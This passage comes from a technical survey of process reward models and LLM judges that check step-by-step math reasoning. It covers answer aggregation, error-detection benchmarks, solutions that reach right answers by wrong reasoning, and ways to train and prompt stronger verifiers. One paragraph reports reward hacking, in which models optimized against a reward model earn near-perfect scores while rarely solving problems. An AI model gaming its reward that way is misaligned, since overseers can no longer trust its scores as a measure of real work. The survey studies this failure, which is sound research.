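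Ma and Zhang also separate the votes a method corrects from those it spoils:

change in accuracy = (R − D) / N

R is the number of wrong votes that the method corrects, D is the number of right votes that it replaces with wrong answers, and N is the number of cases. In 100 cases, a scorer that corrects five wrong votes and replaces four right ones with wrong answers gains one point, the same as a scorer that corrects one and replaces none. The second scorer is safer if replacing a right answer is harmful.

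Methods that produce new answers can exceed the 9.3-point limit. Ma and Zhang had models write eight programs per problem and replaced the majority answer only if at least six programs agreed on another. This corrected 2.6 wrong majority answers per 100 cases and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Having the same model reason through the problem another eight times rarely changed the answer.

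### Combining votes with step scores

A hybrid rule uses both the number of votes and the PRM's scores. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, proposed two, both of which score a trace by its lowest step:

- *Hybrid majority reward vote* accepts the most frequent answer if at least half of the traces agree on it. Otherwise it takes the answer from the highest-scoring trace.
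- *Weighted reward-frequency vote* computes each answer's average score and its number of votes, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the answers, and averages the two.

In set A above, 45 has exactly half of the votes, so the first rule wrongly accepts it. The second rule gives 27 a 1 for its average score and 0.75 for its votes, for a mean of 0.875. It gives 45 a 0.4 and a 1, for a mean of 0.70, so it returns 27. Both rules return 27 in set B.

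When the traces give only two different answers, the rescaling always gives one answer 1 and the other 0 on each measure. If the votes favour one answer and the scores favour the other, the two tie at 0.5, and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

Han and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. The model solved more than half of the problems on every attempt and never solved about 100, so the method of choosing an answer could matter for fewer than 150. Majority voting was reliable when at least 60 of the 128 solutions were right, but it often failed when fewer than 20 were. The PRM corrected some of those failures but chose wrong answers on other problems where voting succeeded.

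With this model, both hybrids beat majority voting and the PRM alone for all three PRMs tested, on both MATH and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. The second hybrid was usually more reliable. When GPT-4o wrote the solutions, the hybrids did not improve on the PRM alone in two of three GSM-Plus tests. Majority voting had done much worse than the PRM there, so the votes mostly added bad information.

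### Weighted voting with reasoning models

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain voting with PRM-weighted voting on two reasoning models, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The results are averages over four runs, each with 64 traces per problem.

| Model | Benchmark | Majority voting | PRM-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% |
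| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 67.1% | 66.4% |

The average gain is 0.8 points. Each competition has 30 problems, so four runs produce 120 answers, and the largest gain, 2.5 points, is three more correct answers. The PRM may also be poorly suited to the task. It was trained mainly on mathematics, while GPQA-Diamond covers science, and one of the two results on it got worse.

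Weighting votes by a model's own confidence does no better than plain voting. Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, and found no significant improvement in any of the 280 combinations. The weights left the winning answer unchanged 98.5% of the time. When they changed it, the new answer was right in 56.3% of cases. These tests didn't include PRM scores.

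A weak score does less harm when it weights votes than when it alone decides which answer to choose. Using the same 256 traces per question, Zhou and colleagues got 79.6% accuracy when they weighted each trace's vote by its self-certainty rank, but 73.9% when they took the answer from the single trace with the highest self-certainty.

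## Why do step scorers accept steps that sound right but are wrong?

Many scorers mostly check whether a step agrees with its context, and a wrong step can pass that check. Labels based on final answers make this worse because they reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Scorers also struggle with incomplete arguments, because these may contain no false statement. Open PRMs that do well on ordinary competition problems do far worse on proofs written by strong models. Large reasoning models judge better, but in tests from April 2026 even the best misjudged about one proof in eight.

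### How researchers test error detection

The most widely used test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A scorer must find the first wrong step in each solution, if there is one, and its performance is reported as a balanced F1.

The annotators often disagreed, even though they had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same verdict, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The hardest cases were probably among them, so the benchmark may be easier than the problems it draws on.

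Every scorer did worse on harder problems, but PRM scores dropped the most. Skywork-PRM-7B dropped from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that wrote critiques, dropped only from 93.2 to 82.4. PRMs have improved slowly since then. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, released in January 2025, still had the best overall score in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The benchmark leaves strong judges little room to improve, because o1-mini already averaged 87.9 in 2024 and the decision model in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* ranked the steps almost perfectly.

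A single score doesn't show which errors a scorer misses. To test this, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o insert particular kinds of fault into correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved more than 92% of the changes. The metric, PRMScore, is a weighted combination of the F1 scores for right steps and wrong steps. Random guessing gets 50. The table shows some of the results, with an average over 14 open PRMs.

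| Inserted fault | People | Average PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 |
| False statement made with high confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 |
| Subtle change that leaves a statement looking correct | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 |
| Missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 |

The Qwen PRM did best on errors stated with confidence, so an assertive tone alone doesn't seem to make it accept a wrong step. Subtle changes were only slightly harder to detect than plain falsehoods, but missing premises were much harder. Its low scores on redundant steps mean less, because a redundant step can be correct, and a PRM that learned to judge correctness should accept it.

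Some PRMs rarely reject a step. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the right steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Such a scorer can still be useful for choosing answers. The Math-Shepherd PRM had a PRMScore of 47.0, worse than guessing, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5. Yet in best-of-8 selection, Math-Shepherd averaged 74.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 73.4%. Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between PRMScore and best-of-8 results. The best-of-8 results all lay within 2.4 points, so their order is partly luck, but they are clearly a poor measure of error detection.

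Hard2Verify, from October 2025, is the hardest of the three tests. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from 10 recent olympiads and similar competitions, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write exam-style solutions. People spent more than 500 hours labelling 200 of these solutions. The models made all the errors themselves, and 42% of the steps were wrong. Most of the problems require a proof, so a scorer can't do well just by knowing the final answer.

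The table compares balanced F1 for finding the first error.

| Scorer | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, as judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 had the best result of the 29 models tested, at 69.7. That was in October 2025, and newer models may well do better.

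Llama's score is so low because it approved nearly everything. Its published scores imply that, when it judged every step separately, it accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. The Qwen PRM's 37.3 is better than chance, since solutions have about nine steps and a guesser would rarely name the exact first error. Pandit and colleagues call this score well below random guessing, but they assume that a guesser would be right half the time on flawed solutions.

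The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 also has more than one cause. The problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the grading is stricter. On Hard2Verify, a step that derives one claim from another gets no credit unless the solution has properly justified the earlier claim. A PRM trained on more lenient labels will accept many steps that fail this rule, and these count as missed errors even though they reflect a difference in grading standards.

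### Checking whether a solution fits together

The failed pencil trace shows why agreement between steps isn't enough. Without the question, "25% of 36 is 9" followed by "36 + 9 = 45" reads like a correct calculation of a 25% surcharge. Only the question, which mentions a discount, shows that the addition is wrong.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests how much PRMs use the question when scoring solutions to mathematics problems. The paper changes the PRM's input and measures how far each solution's score moves from its original value. Different versions remove the question, remove half of the steps, leave only the final answer, swap in a question from another problem, or replace the numbers in the question with random ones.

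Removing the question generally changed the scores least, while leaving only the final answer changed them a lot. On GSM8K, altering the numbers in the question had a larger effect than removing the question.

They then used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks for two PRMs. The first PRM was used with a 7-billion-parameter solver and the second with a 1-billion-parameter solver.

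| Input to the PRM | Skywork PRM, best of 16 | Llama PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| No second half of the steps | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 23.2% |
| No selection, one solution only | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Without the question, both PRMs kept more than three quarters of their advantage over a single solution, so most of the information they used to choose must have been in the solutions.

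Xu and colleagues conclude that these models assess coherence and don't really understand the problem, but the results support the first claim better than the second. Replacing the question with one from another problem cut the Skywork PRM's advantage by about half and made the Llama PRM worse than no selection, so both compare the solution with the question when they have one. A scorer that looks for contradictions would behave this way, since a missing question can't contradict the solution. Solutions also tend to repeat the numbers and conditions they use, so a PRM can reconstruct much of the question without seeing it.

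Such a scorer is likely to catch an error that contradicts an earlier line but miss a misreading that underlies the whole solution. It may also have learned the same misconception as the solver, as with the self-consistent errors that a model repeats in every sample. These weaknesses become more serious when a model is trained on the scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that models optimized against a PRM can earn nearly perfect scores while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

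### Learning from lucky solutions

A model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 might write 2π × 2 = 4π. This uses the formula for the circumference, but the area is also 4π, so a label based on the final answer marks the solution as correct. Scoring the step with rollouts has the same problem, because continuations from the wrong formula will usually end in 4π and give the step a score close to 1.

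Lucky solutions, which reach the right answer despite a wrong step, are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The GSM8K figure is lower than the 6.8% (60 of 879 responses) in the previous section. Zheng and colleagues suggest that lucky solutions are one reason why PRMs trained on rollouts did badly on the harder problems. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't compare PRMs trained with and without lucky solutions.

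*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap in solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for correct answers. The models answered 80.1% of 146 competition problems correctly, but mathematics graduate students judged only 39.7% of the solutions to be sound. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

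One fault they counted was guessing, where a model checks a few cases, finds a pattern and assumes it always holds. This can be a sensible way to solve a problem that asks only for a number, although it doesn't prove the answer. The frequency of lucky solutions therefore depends partly on whether the task requires a proof.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers detect lucky solutions, which reach the right answer through a flawed derivation. These made up 17% of the responses first collected for college-level science and engineering problems. The team then built a benchmark of 2,530 solutions that are hard to judge, and 18 experts labelled both the answer and the reasoning. On the lucky solutions, a specialized verifier called CompassVerifier gave the right verdict only 4.7% of the time, compared with 29.4% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for GPT-OSS-120B.

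CompassVerifier's result is unsurprising, because it is designed to compare final answers. The figure for GPT-OSS-120B probably understates the model's ability on ordinary solutions. Wang and colleagues had it judge each candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, so they selected cases that were difficult for it.

They also trained models in two ways, once with a reward for every right answer and once with a reward only if GPT-OSS-120B also approved the reasoning. The stricter reward raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one, but the larger model's accuracy on SuperGPQA fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. Using the verifier improved average scores even though it had missed more than half of the lucky solutions in a hard test.

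### When the fault is an omission

A step scorer that looks for false statements can miss a faulty inference between true ones. For example, a proof might show that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and conclude that it is even for every n. The three calculations and the conclusion are correct, but the proof leaves out the reason the conclusion is true. n² + n equals n(n + 1), and n and n + 1 can't both be odd.

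This fits the PRMBench results, where missing premises were much harder than false statements for the Qwen PRM but only slightly harder for people.

Pandit and colleagues describe two similar errors from Hard2Verify that the judge Seed-OSS-36B approved. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general identity after proving it at a single point. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out.

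Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, observed two ways judges come to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes a judge supplied a missing argument itself, then approved the proof as if the argument had been there. At other times it repeated the proof's flawed reasoning and declared it valid. They saw both failures in all the models they studied. The first is a side effect of mathematical skill, since a judge can fill the gap only if it can complete the proof.

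### Mistakes by people and mistakes by models

Most judges and PRMs learn from model-written text, so it is unclear how well they handle human errors. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems. For comparison, the same four models graded 224 answers to those problems written by language models playing the role of a student. Experts graded both sets with the same scoring rules. The table shows how often each judge was off by at least two points.

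| Judge | Answers by models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Unclear scoring rules can't explain why Gemini's scores differ from the experts', because a second human grader was never off by two points on a sample of 50 student answers. Mao and colleagues examined 64 large disagreements between Gemini and the experts. In 26, the main issue was how severely to penalize an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit where the rules allowed none. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

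One explanation is that models make mistakes in more predictable ways than students do. A small language model gave an average probability of 0.33 to the most likely token in the next step of a model's faulty reasoning, but only 0.11 for a student's. Human errors also varied more in meaning. Rewriting 72 misgraded student answers in a standard style still left 89% of the grades off by two points or more, and none of three other prompting or voting methods reduced the rate of large grading errors.

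Some of the gap may have other causes. The student answers went through handwriting recognition and translation, which can introduce errors despite careful checks. The mistakes in the two sets also may not be equally serious. With only 14 problems, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Results on one source of errors may not carry over to another, which matters when scoring a model's own traces. Similarly, in Tsui's experiments, models corrected inserted errors much more readily than errors that models had made themselves. PRMBench's inserted faults are therefore useful for comparing kinds of error, but are a weaker guide to how many natural errors a PRM will miss.

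### Errors that a trace takes back

All three benchmarks use fairly tidy solutions, with averages of about 5 to 13 steps. A long trace can have hundreds of steps, and some are wrong because they are part of trying out an idea. The usual definitions of a wrong step don't fit these steps well.

In the repaired pencil trace, the model adds the discount in Step 3 and corrects itself in Step 4. Step 3 is the first error under ProcessBench's rule, and the solution counts as flawed. Step 4 can be right under Hard2Verify's rule because it doesn't build on the mistake, but a single wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. Step 3 would also count as redundant under PRMBench's definition, since the solution works without it. These rules don't establish whether the answer of 27 can be trusted.

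It helps to ask whether a step was wrong when the model wrote it and whether the final answer depends on it. Four invented variations on the pencil problem show how the answers to these questions can differ.

| Behaviour of the trace | Was the step wrong? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the discount covers only one pencil, then rejects the idea | no, the model only raised a possibility | no |
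| Adds the discount, then subtracts it and answers 27 | yes | no |
| Adds the discount, writes that this was a mistake, but still answers 45 | yes | yes |
| Correctly gets 27, then changes it to 45 | no, but the change was | yes, on the change |

Marking only the first error treats the second and third traces alike, although only one ends in the right answer. Yang and colleagues' "error cessation" rule handles the second trace better because it accepts the correction as a valid step. For the third trace, a scorer must detect that later steps still use a claim the model explicitly retracted.

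A false statement isn't always an error. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes the opposite of the claim and deliberately derives something impossible. Every step can be valid even though some of the statements are false.

An ordinary PRM can address only the first question, because it scores each step before processing the later steps that show whether the answer depends on it. The bidirectional PRM described earlier does use later steps, as does ParaStepVerifier, which Guo and colleagues developed to judge each step with the whole solution in view. But ParaStepVerifier still judges a step only by what came before it and rejects the whole solution if any step fails, so it would reject the repaired pencil trace without a further rule for corrections.

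Checking steps one at a time can also make a judge too strict. Naik and colleagues found that a prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading led models to reject many correct proofs. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs, by 27.3 points. They suggest that the judges may have overlooked how one part of a proof resolves an apparent problem in another.

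### How much do better training and stronger judges help?

One response to these weaknesses is to train PRMs on harder errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two models against each other. A generator rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and a PRM judges it. The generator gets 1 point if the PRM accepts the wrong step and 0 if the PRM rejects it, but loses 1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gains 1 point for a right judgment and loses 1 for a wrong one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors.

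Juneja and colleagues report that using this PRM to guide a solver raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average over the strongest PRM baseline, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. The gain may be smaller, since weighting all five mathematics benchmarks equally gives a lead of about 2.3 points over the strongest trained competitor for the four solvers in their main comparison. These figures measure solver accuracy, so they don't show how many more errors the PRM catches.

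The method is also limited by its automatic check, which determines whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution. This works better for altered calculations than for missing arguments, which are the hardest errors for scorers to detect.

Letting the verifier reason for longer has a larger measured effect, as GPT-OSS-120B's results on Hard2Verify showed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right overall verdict on 77.1% of solutions without extended reasoning and 87.0% with it. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 85.6% to 88.0%.

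Dividing the work into steps may also help, but the evidence is harder to interpret. With ParaStepVerifier, Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for spotting flawed solutions rose from 75.9 to 83.4. This is an ordinary F1 with flawed solutions as the positive class. About 60% of the solutions to the 146 answer-finding problems were flawed, so a judge that rejected all of them would score about 75 on those problems. The starting score was therefore weak, and the improvement matters more than the scores themselves suggest.

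Stronger general-purpose judges come closest to solving the problem. Naik and colleagues tested six models as judges of olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller open models rejected correct proofs about as often as the two frontier models did, but they accepted 13 percentage points more of the flawed proofs on average.

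Better prompts removed much of that difference. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to search for prompts that would expose errors GPT-OSS-120B had missed, and 12 prompts together caught nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One prompt used the model's habit of filling gaps to detect them, by having it repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was substantial.

Used alone, such prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. The final method therefore makes 12 calls with a mix of general and specialized prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight approve it. This method raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1 points, and in several cases they matched the frontier models. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one prompt had barely helped on Hard2Verify. Different prompts seem to help because each makes the model look for a different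 kind of error.

These are verdicts on whole proofs, though, and a judge can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Finding the step that fails is harder. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 89.5 at deciding whether a solution contained an error, but 69.7 at locating the first error.
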